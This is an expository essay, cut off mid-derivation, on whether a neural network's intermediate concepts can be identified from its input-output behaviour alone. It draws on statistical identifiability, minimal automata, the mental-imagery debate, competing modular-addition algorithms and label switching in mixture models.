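# Can a Model's Intermediate Concepts Be Identified from Its Input-Output Behaviour?

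## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Researchers often explain a language model's answer by naming a step that came before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The natural explanation is that the model first found that Dallas is in Texas, then recalled the capital of Texas. A lookup table pairing cities with state capitals would also give "Austin", but it would not contain the word "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues considered an alternative of this kind, in which the model had memorised the completion from a similar training sentence, and they looked inside the network for the Texas step.

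An observer who sees only questions and answers cannot do that. Asking about more cities does not help, because a longer table could include Oakland and Houston as well as Dallas. Simplicity does not clearly favour the two-step account either. For a thousand cities, the table needs a thousand entries, while the two-step route needs a thousand entries from city to state and another fifty from state to capital. The intermediate step saves space only when other questions reuse it, such as who governs the state containing Dallas.

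Identifiability concerns whether even unlimited observations could settle such a question. Economists and statisticians gave the idea its general form around 1950, with models of markets and mental abilities in mind. It also came up in mathematical biology, where *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) examines how much input-output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely.

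### Observationally equivalent models

The *input-output behaviour* of a system is the outputs, or output probabilities, that it gives for each input, regardless of how it computes them. For a language model, this is the probability of every possible next word after every possible text. An *explanatory model* is an analyst's simpler description of the system, with named steps between input and output. For example, an analyst might describe a system as going from a city to its state, and then to the state's capital. The state is the *intermediate concept*. Statisticians would call it a *latent variable*, which is a variable that a model includes but nobody observes.

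Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, stated the problem for latent variables in general. They define a *structure* as a probability distribution for the latent variables together with the relationships that link them to the observed variables, and a *model* as a set of structures. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observations, but several structures may generate the same one. Such structures are *observationally equivalent*. No statistical procedure can choose between them, because they share a distribution and, as Koopmans and Reiersol write, "anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference".

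Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, treated the case where a finite list of numbers, the parameters, picks out each structure. Write θ for such a list and P_θ(y | x) for the probability of output y on input x. Then θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if

P_θ(y | x) = P_θ′(y | x) for every x and y.

(Rothenberg wrote the condition for the distribution of y alone; the extension to outputs given inputs is straightforward.) The *equivalence class* of θ is the set of all parameter values equivalent to it, which are the values the evidence cannot rule out. A quantity g(θ) is *identifiable* if it is constant on each equivalence class, so that g(θ) = g(θ′) whenever θ and θ′ are equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) define the term this way for functions of the parameters in *identification*, a dictionary entry for economists. Defining it for functions matters because some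 quantities can be identifiable in a model whose full list of parameters is not.

In the Dallas case, suppose the model contains two candidates, the two-step account and the table, which give the same output probabilities for every input and are therefore equivalent. The two-step account has a state variable between city and capital, and the table does not, so behaviour does not identify whether there is such a variable. The capital that follows Dallas is identifiable, since both candidates give Austin.

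An analyst could exclude tables from the start, but the Texas step would then count as identifiable only because of that exclusion. Koopmans and Reiersol wanted researchers to choose a model based on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity, but never because they wished to make some interesting quantity identifiable.

The equivalence class depends on what the observer can do as well as on what the analyst assumes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. An observer can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet. A claim that something is identifiable must therefore specify the set of candidates and the kind of observation.

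### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Suppose a system multiplies its input x by an unknown number b to get an intermediate value z, then multiplies z by another unknown number a:

z = bx and y = az, so y = abx.

An observer who inputs 1 and gets 6 learns that ab = 6. Inputting 2 and getting 12, or 10 and getting 60, adds no information. The pairs (a, b) = (2, 3), (6, 1), (−2, −3) and (0.5, 12) all fit, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6. That curve is the equivalence class. The product ab is constant along it and therefore identifiable, while a, b and the ratio a/b vary. The intermediate value z for input 1 could be 3, 1, −3 or 12, but in every candidate, z for input 2 is twice z for input 1. So, assuming both steps are multiplications, the observer knows z except for its unit and sign.

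Estimation is a different problem. If random noise disturbs each reading of y, a few readings give only a rough value for the product. More readings bring that estimate closer to 6, but they don't help estimate a alone. The likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the parameters, has a ridge along the curve instead of a single peak, and more readings make the ridge steeper but not shorter. Franklin Fisher's encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* describes the same ridge for a variable whose average is the difference of two unknown parameters, and adds that the problem would remain even without randomness.

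The failure is easy to miss because software may still return numbers. Fisher imagines two readings of that variable, with small errors that change the coefficients from 1 and −1 to 0.99 and −1.01 for one reading and to 1.01 and −0.99 for the other. Least squares now produces an estimate of each parameter, but each estimate is meaningless because its variance is about 2,500 times that of the estimated difference between the parameters.

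Rothenberg's article contains a test that catches such cases. The information matrix measures how strongly the distribution of the observations responds to small changes in the parameters. Under mild conditions, a parameter value is *locally* identifiable, meaning that no equivalent value lies close by, exactly when this matrix is nonsingular (has a nonzero determinant). For y = abx with normally distributed noise of known size, the matrix is proportional to

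| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

and its determinant, a²b² − (ab)², is zero whatever a and b are. Raising a by one per cent and lowering b to match changes nothing observable. A nonzero determinant is weaker reassurance than it looks, though. In y = a²x the values a = 3 and a = −3 are equivalent but far apart, so the test finds no fault although the sign of a is lost. Exchanging the names of latent states produces scattered equivalents of this sort.

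Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) stress in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that identifiability is a property of the model, so no estimation method removes the problem. They compare two ways a sequence of heads and tails could arise. If it came from an ordinary biased coin, the only parameter is the chance of heads, which can be estimated from enough tosses. If a computer drew a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printed "heads" whenever the number was positive, only the ratio μ/σ can be estimated from the results. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 10.

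A different kind of evidence does help. In the multiplication example, one reading of z at a nonzero input would determine both numbers, since b is z divided by x and a then follows from the product. Setting z by hand and observing y would also work. A convention such as b = 1 gives unique numbers too, but it only picks one member of the class to represent the rest.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found a close counterpart in small networks whose units compute parity, that is, whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. When some units go unrecorded, recordings of the others depend on the hidden units only through the product of their reliabilities. Different sets of reliabilities with the same product therefore can't be distinguished, no matter how long the recordings are, but a single intervention on one hidden unit distinguishes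 them. They also constructed two systems, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, that have the same output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, whereas recording one interior unit identifies the system with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### Levels of recovery

Under the definition so far, any one quantity is either identifiable or not, but a set of latent variables can be identifiable to different degrees, depending on how much the members of an equivalence class can differ. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, illustrate these degrees with an electrical circuit in which sensors record a resistor. The readings depend on the ambient temperature T and the current I, which can vary freely and which determine the resistance and voltage. A method that tries to recover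 the pair (T, I) from the readings might produce any of the following.

| Level of recovery | Example of what the method returns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | (T, I) | Nothing |
| Up to permutation and rescaling | (0.5I, −2T) | Order, units and sign |
| Up to a separate function of each variable | (I³, tanh T) | Order, and the shape of each scale |
| Up to a linear map | (T + I, T − 2I) | Which combinations are the original variables |
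| Not at all | Curved mixtures of T and I, with no known rule for undoing them | What the separate variables are |

Exact recovery of latent variables is rare. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that both the latent variables and the map from them to the observations are hidden, so some ambiguity generally remains unless assumptions remove it. Recovery up to permutation and rescaling is usually good enough for an explanation that names concepts, because each recovered variable still tracks only one original variable. The same paper describes a weaker case in which only blocks of variables are recovered. Each group of recovered variables then matches one group of originals, but the variables within a group may be mixed.

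Recovery up to a linear map preserves all the information but does not identify the individual variables. If the method returns T + I and T − 2I, neither number is the temperature, although someone with a few labelled temperatures could work out which combination of the two is. Classical factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, starts with the same kind of ambiguity, which researchers commonly reduce by convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026), for instance, gives the latent variables unit variance and zero correlation, and notes that one can drop the zero correlation to allow for related factors. Like setting b = 1, such a convention narrows the possible answers without adding evidence about which factors are real.

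### Three kinds of intermediate variable

"The intermediate variable" can refer to a variable that generated the data, a variable in an analyst's explanatory model, or a state that a network passes through to reach an output. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give each its own letter, with G for the factors in the world that cause an observation, H for the concepts that a human observer has names for, and M for the machine's own representation. They argue that G and H can differ arbitrarily. For example, an apple looks ripe because of biological processes in the tree that most people could not describe, while "redness" is a concept everybody uses but does not cause the apple's appearance.

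For the Dallas question, the generating variables are whatever produced the training text, presumably including many writers' knowledge that Dallas is in Texas. The analyst's variable is "the state", with fifty possible values. The network's states are its *activations*, the numbers it computes at its internal layers for a given input. These three can differ. For example, a network might learn a plain table of cities and capitals from text whose writers all thought of the state first. The Texas step would then be part of both the process that produced the text and the analyst's description, but not part of the network's computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network may use computations unlike those that generated its training data, so a mechanism found inside it is only a hypothesis about the world.

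Most identifiability theorems concern the generating variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the search for a good representation as recovering "the original latent variables that were assumed to generate the data". Causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover cause-and-effect variables from raw observations, also assumes that true variables exist and produce the observations through an unknown process. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers who interpret trained networks have no true concept labels to serve as those variables. A theorem of this type may show that the causes of some text can be recovered from the text. We need a further argument to establish whether a particular network computes with those causes, or whether "the state" is one of them. We therefore need to check which of the three kinds of variable each result covers.

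The generating variables can be described in more than one way. Temperature and current are enough to describe the resistor circuit, but a list that adds resistance and voltage is just as correct. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues hold that the choice depends on the task and cannot be made from the representation alone. Activations are latent only to an outsider, since anyone who runs the network on their own machine can read all of them. But that person still has to find out which pattern among thousands of numbers, if any, plays the role that the explanatory model gives to "Texas".

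## How many intermediate steps fit one input-output function

An observer who knows a system's output for every possible input, but has no access to its activations, cannot determine from this knowledge which intermediate step the system uses.

1. Write the system's input-output behaviour as a function f of the input x.
2. An explanation with one intermediate step writes f as two functions in sequence. The function h turns x into an intermediate value z, and g turns z into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)).
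3. Let r be any invertible relabelling of the intermediate values. Replace h with h′(x) = r(h(x)) and g with g′(z) = g(r⁻¹(z)). Then g′(h′(x)) = g(r⁻¹(r(h(x)))) = g(h(x)) = f(x), so the new pair has the same behaviour.
4. Other pairs also reproduce f, although no relabelling turns their intermediate values into those of the original pair.
5. Therefore f does not determine h.

Relabelling alone would be a mild problem, because an analyst who writes "43" for Texas has the same account of the Dallas answer as one who writes "Texas". The fourth premise creates a more serious problem. A system could go from a city to its county, and then from the county to the state capital. This route always works because every county lies in one state. But Texas has many counties, so the counties can't be a relabelling of the states.

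Behaviour does put one limit on h. It can give two inputs the same intermediate value only if f gives them the same output, because g cannot separate inputs that h has merged. Apart from labels, then, h is a way of sorting inputs into groups, and any sorting works if all the inputs in each group have the same output. The finest sorting puts every input in its own group, which leaves the whole computation to g as a lookup table. In the coarsest, each group contains all the inputs with a given output, so h does the whole computation and g only converts group labels into outputs.

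The capital question is an awkward example of that second extreme. Each state has one capital and no two states' capitals share a name, so sorting cities by state is the same as sorting them by capital. The system's behaviour shows that it treats Dallas and Houston alike and Oakland differently. But "Texas" and "Austin" label the same group of cities, and nothing in f identifies one as an intermediate step towards the other.

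### The parity of three bits

A system can compute the parity of three bits through any of three different intermediate steps. Let the bits be a, b and c, and let the output be 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The XOR of two bits, written ⊕, is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The system can first find a ⊕ b, b ⊕ c or a ⊕ c, and then XOR the result with the remaining bit.

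| a b c | a ⊕ b | b ⊕ c | a ⊕ c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three routes give the output in the last column for all eight possible inputs. The intermediate bits are not relabellings of each other. In the first two rows, for example, a ⊕ b stays at 0 while b ⊕ c changes from 0 to 1, so renaming the values of a ⊕ b could not produce b ⊕ c.

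Neither simplicity nor any other tie-breaker can choose between a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c if it depends only on f. Swapping a and c leaves f unchanged but turns a ⊕ b into b ⊕ c, so a rule that selected one would have to select the other for the same reason. Counting operations doesn't separate them either, because each route needs exactly two XORs.

These three are a small part of the full set. Four of the eight inputs have output 0 and four have output 1. Four items can be grouped in 15 ways, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 ways to group the inputs so that each group has a single output. These include the XOR routes (with the leftover bit carried along), the route that counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd, and the lookup table. For the parity of four bits, the same calculation gives more than 17 million.

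### What behaviour does fix

Behaviour is more informative about systems that take their inputs one at a time, because the observer can stop after any input and try different continuations. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who feeds symbols to a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states and reads its outputs. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging indistinguishable states reduces the number of states without changing the machine's behaviour.

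A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 describes the end point of this merging without mentioning the inside of the machine at all. Call two input histories interchangeable if every continuation leads to the same verdict after one as after the other. Sort all histories into groups of interchangeable ones. If the number of groups is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine with that behaviour, and this smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states. (In a deterministic machine, the current state and the next symbol settle the next state.)

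A machine reads bits and reports after each one whether the number of ones so far is odd. The histories 11 and 000 both contain an even number of ones, so the machine's later reports will be the same after either, whatever bits follow. The reports after 11 and 10 differ. Histories therefore fall into two groups, each with its own state, "even" or "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

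If the three bits arrive in the order a, b, c, the state after two of them is a ⊕ b. The three routes no longer fit equally well, because the observer now sees reports on incomplete inputs and c cannot affect the state before it arrives. Neither condition holds for a system that receives all three bits at once and answers once.

Even in the sequential case, the theorem describes the smallest machine, which may not be the one being studied. Another machine could count ones modulo four, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and report "odd" in states 1 and 3. It gives the same outputs as the two-state machine on every sequence. It is in state 2 after 11 and state 0 after 000, but no output distinguishes these two states.

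Parity can still be computed from the larger machine's state, since 0 and 2 mean even. The same is true of every deterministic machine with the right behaviour. Two input histories that lead to the same state must give the same outputs for any later inputs, so the state has to preserve at least the distinctions in the smallest machine. Behaviour therefore sets a minimum on what a system keeps track of, but no maximum. The minimum does not imply that the system stores parity separately. For inputs of limited length, a device could store every bit and count the ones afresh for each report. Researchers have since used the Myhill-Nerode theorem to design tests of the world models in trained networks.

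The theorem requires knowing the verdict on every history, but a real experiment ends. A machine could give the correct parity for a million bits and the wrong parity afterwards. Moore proved that any finite experiment leaves such alternatives open unless the experimenter already knows a limit on the number of states. The theorem also requires the machines to be deterministic. In a nondeterministic machine, a state and a symbol may allow several next states, and the machine accepts a sequence if any possible path accepts it. Several smallest machines of this kind, with different structures, can accept exactly the same sequences.

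A similar result covers systems whose state is a list of numbers. In a linear system in discrete time, the state z, input u and output y obey

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cz(t),

where A, B and C are matrices. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the input-output relation determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Roughly, this is the part that inputs can steer and that leaves a trace in the outputs. Tether (1970) adds that this part has the fewest state variables of any system with the same input-output relation. All the systems of that smallest size are versions of each other. An invertible matrix S takes one to another by replacing A, B and C with SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹.

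With a single state variable, the matrices are numbers. Let z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + u(t) and y(t) = z(t), so one input of 1 produces the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Measuring the state in units half as large gives w = 2z, with w(t+1) = 0.5w(t) + 2u(t) and y(t) = 0.5w(t), and the outputs are the same. The observer can identify the decay rate of 0.5 but not the unit, as with y = abx. With two state variables, S can also mix them, so the observer can recover the state only up to a linear map. *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* extends the uniqueness result to a broad class of smooth nonlinear systems, where the change of coordinates may also be nonlinear.

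A real system can have more internal states than its function requires. Training selects a network for its outputs, perhaps with a penalty on large weights, and neither criterion requires the fewest possible states. Brains and engineered devices often contain spare capacity and duplicated parts. When a system computes a function in one go, the smallest intermediate variable is the output itself, as in the capital example, so it can't help explain the computation. Assuming minimality in that case means assuming that there is no intermediate step.

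### Pictures or propositions

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s, in a dispute about how the mind represents what it pictures. Imagery theorists held that it uses a spatial, picture-like format, while propositional theorists held that it uses abstract descriptions like those used in logic. Anderson (1978), who had defended the propositional side, argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour could not decide between them.

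Anderson's proof is the relabelling argument applied to a whole sequence of steps. Let E encode a stimulus as an internal representation, T transform that representation, and D turn the result into a response. Let r be a one-to-one translation from pictures into propositions, with an inverse that a machine can compute. Then define a propositional model by

E\* = rE, T\* = rTr⁻¹ and D\* = Dr⁻¹.

Running the three steps in order gives D\*T\*E\* = Dr⁻¹rTr⁻¹rE = DTE, so the responses are identical. The rival passes through a translated copy of every intermediate state, so it also matches reaction times if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original. If translating back and forth takes extra time, Anderson allows the rival to run its operations faster.

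Anderson used an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard to show that such rivals need not be absurd. Participants saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the imagery model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns it in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's propositional model, the letter R is a list of six line segments with their lengths, shapes, end points and angles relative to an axis. Turning the letter changes only the angles. If the system changes them by small amounts at a time, letters with a greater tilt take longer to judge, as in the imagery model.

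The construction covers only relabellings, so in one way it is narrower than the general argument. The propositional rival keeps every distinction in the picture. Anderson accepted the odd consequence that, at a useful level of abstraction, the two systems may not differ in any interesting way. A critic could reply that if the states correspond one to one, we have learned a good deal about the computation from behaviour, and only the format is in doubt.

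Anderson also considered evidence other than behaviour. A single abstract code would be more parsimonious, since one set of laws would then cover pictures and words, but separate codes could be more efficient. The programming language INTERLISP had separate formats for lists, arrays and strings because each made different operations fast, and he found the analogous case for three mental codes persuasive. He thought such criteria might establish how many codes there are, but not what kind. Direct physiological observation could settle the matter in principle, though he thought this unlikely. The known differences between the brain's hemispheres did not settle it, because propositions about visual things could be stored in the right hemisphere.

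Several critics thought Anderson had given up too much. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supported Anderson's conclusion. The fallacies he alleged included the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. Without such a function, the formats can produce qualitatively different performance. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since Anderson's guarantee of mimicry depends on that function, r, but it doesn't establish how many of the theories psychologists took seriously fail the condition.

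Zenon Pylyshyn, another propositional theorist, accepted part of the argument but rejected its general pessimism. In an article on mental rotation, he wrote that a propositional model could easily produce the same reaction times (Pylyshyn, 1979). In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) distinguished weak equivalence, where two mechanisms have the same input-output behaviour, from strong equivalence, where they also go through the same steps. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, one by plugging values into an equation and the other because each time reflects the number of operations performed. He argued that psychologists would prefer the second theory and would be right to treat the steps as a matter of fact.

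Response times can distinguish models that agree on every answer, because f does not include them. How well they do so depends on what else the analyst knows. Anderson's rival model can match any pattern of times if the analyst can assign any speed to its operations. Pylyshyn's notion of a *functional architecture*, the set of basic operations built into the system, removes some of that freedom. If other experiments had already shown which operations are basic and how long each takes, the analyst could not adjust the rival's speeds for letters alone. The two sides disagree less about logic than about whether anyone can determine the architecture independently.

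Errors can be evidence for an intermediate step. Suppose a system finds a city's state and then looks up that state's capital. If it links Texas to the wrong capital, it will give the wrong answer for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, whereas one faulty entry in a table that maps each city directly to a capital affects only one answer. These errors are part of the input-output function f, so a table with three faulty entries would match them too. They still favour the two-step account, because one fault explains all three.

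Pylyshyn (1978), in *Computational models and empirical constraints*, lists evidence about intermediate states, relative complexity and separate components, but calls such experimental methods relatively weak compared with requiring a model to perform a wide range of tasks. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, is more sceptical. He holds that the available evidence, including reaction times, cannot favour one computational model over another unless the model's states correspond to types of brain state.

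### Two algorithms for modular addition, or one

Researchers know an artificial network's exact architecture and can read every weight. Modular addition became a common test of whether this is enough to find the algorithm the network uses. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. With 59 as the divisor, 40 + 30 gives 11.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on this task with 59. They reported two algorithms. Both begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that emerges in training. They differ in the next step:

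- **Clock** adds the two angles, which gives the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)). Neel Nanda and colleagues had described this method earlier. It requires the network to multiply its inputs.
- **Pizza** takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line reveals the answer.

*Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)* gives the algebra for Pizza. The midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point at angle w(a+b)/2. The next layer doubles the angle, which removes the ambiguity about which side of the centre the midpoint lies on. The score for a candidate answer c is then

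|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c),

while Clock's score is cos w(a+b−c) alone. The additional factor shrinks towards zero when the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it reached 91.4 per cent.

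Whether Clock and Pizza are observationally equivalent depends on what counts as the output. Every network that solves the task produces the same 59 × 59 table of sums, so an observer who sees only the chosen answers cannot tell the two apart, but one who sees the scores for all 59 candidates can look for the additional factor. Zhong and colleagues rated networks from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that the correct answer's score depended less on the difference between the inputs. A transformer that weighted both inputs equally received 0.17, and one with ordinary attention, which learns how to weight them, received 0.85. After they isolated single circles in the equal-weight network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

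Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network used Pizza and the second used Clock. The score pattern is good evidence for a formula, but a network could compute the same formula in more than one way. For example, it could add the angles as Clock does and then multiply every score by the additional factor. Zhong and colleagues therefore also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's internal representation. This response is symmetric between the two inputs in Pizza but generally not in Clock. The measured symmetry was 99 per cent for the first network and 33 per cent for the second.

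Two papers from 2025 dispute the conclusion in different ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are instances of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a number's remainders on division by several small divisors determine its remainder on division by a large one. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10.

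Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, so the networks use an approximation. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it two full turns and one fifty-ninth of a turn round the circle, so 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours. A unit that is active on one arc of the circle is therefore active for a set of numbers like these, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each set that contains the right answer also contains many wrong ones, but sets from different frequencies overlap in different places, so adding up their contributions makes the correct answer stand out. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the divisor.

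McCracken and colleagues use "abstract algorithm" to mean a template that leaves the low-level implementation open. They compare it to searching a graph level by level, which is the same procedure whichever data structure stores the queue. Clock and Pizza fit the same template because both narrow the answer down frequency by frequency. A coarser description like this is easier to identify because it covers more mechanisms, but it gives less information about each one. For example, an analyst can't tell from the template whether the network adds angles or averages points.

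Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, do address that question, and they find no such difference. They collected all the units in a layer that share a frequency and studied them as a group. In their model, the total input to one unit is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed offsets. If the two offsets are equal, this is the same as

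cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every unit in the group then depends on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. If the offsets are independent, the group depends on four numbers, which together give the positions of both inputs. Under the theorem's conditions, the group cannot have the form that Clock requires.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, two numbers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within the frequency group they examined, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. A network that received its two inputs side by side, rather than added together, needed four numbers. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice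 in networks of these kinds. The difference in scores that had suggested two algorithms was real, but the supposed Clock network was averaging points rather than adding angles at the layer where the two accounts differ.

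## Label switching, and why structure does not supply names

Statisticians who sort data into hidden groups have to live with relabelling. Suppose a measurement y comes from one of two groups. The first makes up 30 per cent of the population and has a mean of 0, the second makes up 70 per cent and has a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density of y is

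p(y) = 0.3 φ(y) + 0.7 φ(y − 3).

This is a *mixture model*, and the two terms are its *components*. Calling the second group "component 1" and the first "component 2" reverses the order of the terms but doesn't change their sum. This exchange of names is called *label switching*. K distinct components can be ordered in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways, all observationally equivalent. That gives 2 solutions here, 24 for four components, 720 for six, and more than 10⁶⁴ for fifty components, one for each American state.

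### Averages over switched labels

An analyst who only wants the best-fitting parameters can take any of the K! solutions. These solutions cause more trouble in Bayesian analysis, which uses the data to update a prior distribution over the parameters to a posterior distribution. Analysts usually explore the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves between sets of parameter values and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They then average the values it visited.

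If the prior treats the components alike, the posterior has an equally high peak for every labelling. In the example, a sampler that works properly spends half its time with component 1 at a mean of 0 and half with component 1 at a mean of 3. With plenty of data, averaging over the samples gives both components a mean of 1.5 and a weight of 0.5. A mixture built from these averages has a single hump at 1.5, which isn't the population mean (0.7 × 3 = 2.1). Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warned that this common way of summarising a posterior "often leads to nonsensical answers".

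One of the oldest mixture analyses shows the effect. In the 1890s the zoologist Walter Weldon measured the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs and suspected that the histogram was lopsided because the sample contained two subspecies. Karl Pearson fitted two bell curves to it. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, refitted the model and shuffled the labels in the sampler's output to show the problem. The means of the two components then had the same distribution, and every crab had a probability of about one half of belonging to component 1. The distribution of each mean still had two peaks, which indicated two groups, but the averages did not show this.

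A sampler's estimates can look cleaner when it has failed to converge. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 points from four equal groups with means of −3, 0, 3 and 6, and ran a popular sampler for 150,000 steps. The estimates separated the four means neatly, but only because the sampler had stayed at one of the 24 equivalent peaks. A sampler that can't move between equivalent peaks may also miss a peak that represents a different explanation of the data. They therefore use label switching as a diagnostic, and conclude that a sampler has not converged if the labels never switch.

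The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint, such as requiring component 1 to have the lower mean. This works when the groups are far apart on the chosen parameter, as with means of 0 and 3. It worked less well when Jasra and colleagues fitted six components to the velocities of 82 galaxies and sorted them by mean, because the distributions of the second and fifth means still had more than one peak. Sorting by weight can be worse. Young (2008), in *An Overview of Mixture Models*, considers two components with weights close to one half. Sampling error can put a group's weight at 0.49 in one draw and 0.51 in the next, so its label changes between draws, and averaging the draws mixes the two groups again.

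Relabelling algorithms instead choose a permutation for each draw so that the draws agree with one another. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, describes a software package with eight methods, of which ordering constraints are the crudest. One, due to Stephens, works as follows:

1. For each draw, calculate the probability that each observation belongs to each component.
2. Average these tables of probabilities over all the draws.
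3. Relabel each draw so that its table comes as close as possible to the average.
4. Recalculate the average and repeat until the match stops improving.

A quicker method picks one good draw as a reference and permutes the others to resemble it.

Green (2018), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, thinks that label switching comes from asking for something that does not exist. The model can also be written as a distribution that puts weight 0.3 on the value 0 and weight 0.7 on the value 3. This *mixing distribution* has no first or second component, so it has no labels to switch. Green holds that analysts can infer only properties of this distribution and of the resulting mixture, such as how much weight lies on means above 2, or the weight of the component with the largest variance. They cannot estimate "the mean of component 1", because the number 1 comes only from the notation, so under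 this view label switching is not a failure of identifiability.

This is right about the numbers 1 and 2, but it doesn't guarantee that the data determine the mixing distribution. Green cites Henry Teicher's 1963 result that the data determine it for mixtures of bell curves but not for mixtures of binomial distributions, which describe counts of successes in a fixed number of trials. For bell curves, the assumed shape of each group makes this possible. A single yes-or-no answer provides no such shape, so finding hidden groups from such answers requires several of them.

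### When the data fix the classes

A *latent class model* assumes that each individual belongs to one of r hidden classes, and that the observed variables are independent within each class. If we know someone's class, knowing one variable doesn't help us predict the others. Any association between the variables across the population must therefore come from the classes.

With two classes and p yes-or-no questions, the model has one free parameter for the size of the first class and two for each question, which are the probabilities of "yes" in each class. There are 2^p possible patterns of answers, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

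| Questions | Parameters | Free probabilities in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Two questions are too few to identify the classes. Suppose a fifth of the population says "yes" to each question with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4. Then half the answers to each question are "yes", and 29 per cent of people say "yes" to both. But two classes of equal size, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, give the same figures. A third question with the same probabilities separates these accounts, because 19.7 per cent of people say "yes" to all three questions in the first and 18.5 per cent in the second.

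Some algebra shows that three questions exclude every other rival too. Let w be the size of the first class and d₁, d₂ and d₃ the differences between the classes in the probability of "yes". The covariance of questions j and k, which measures how far their answers go together, is

c_jk = w(1 − w) d_j d_k.

The corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of all three answers' deviations from their means, is

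t = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) d₁d₂d₃.

The differences cancel in the ratio

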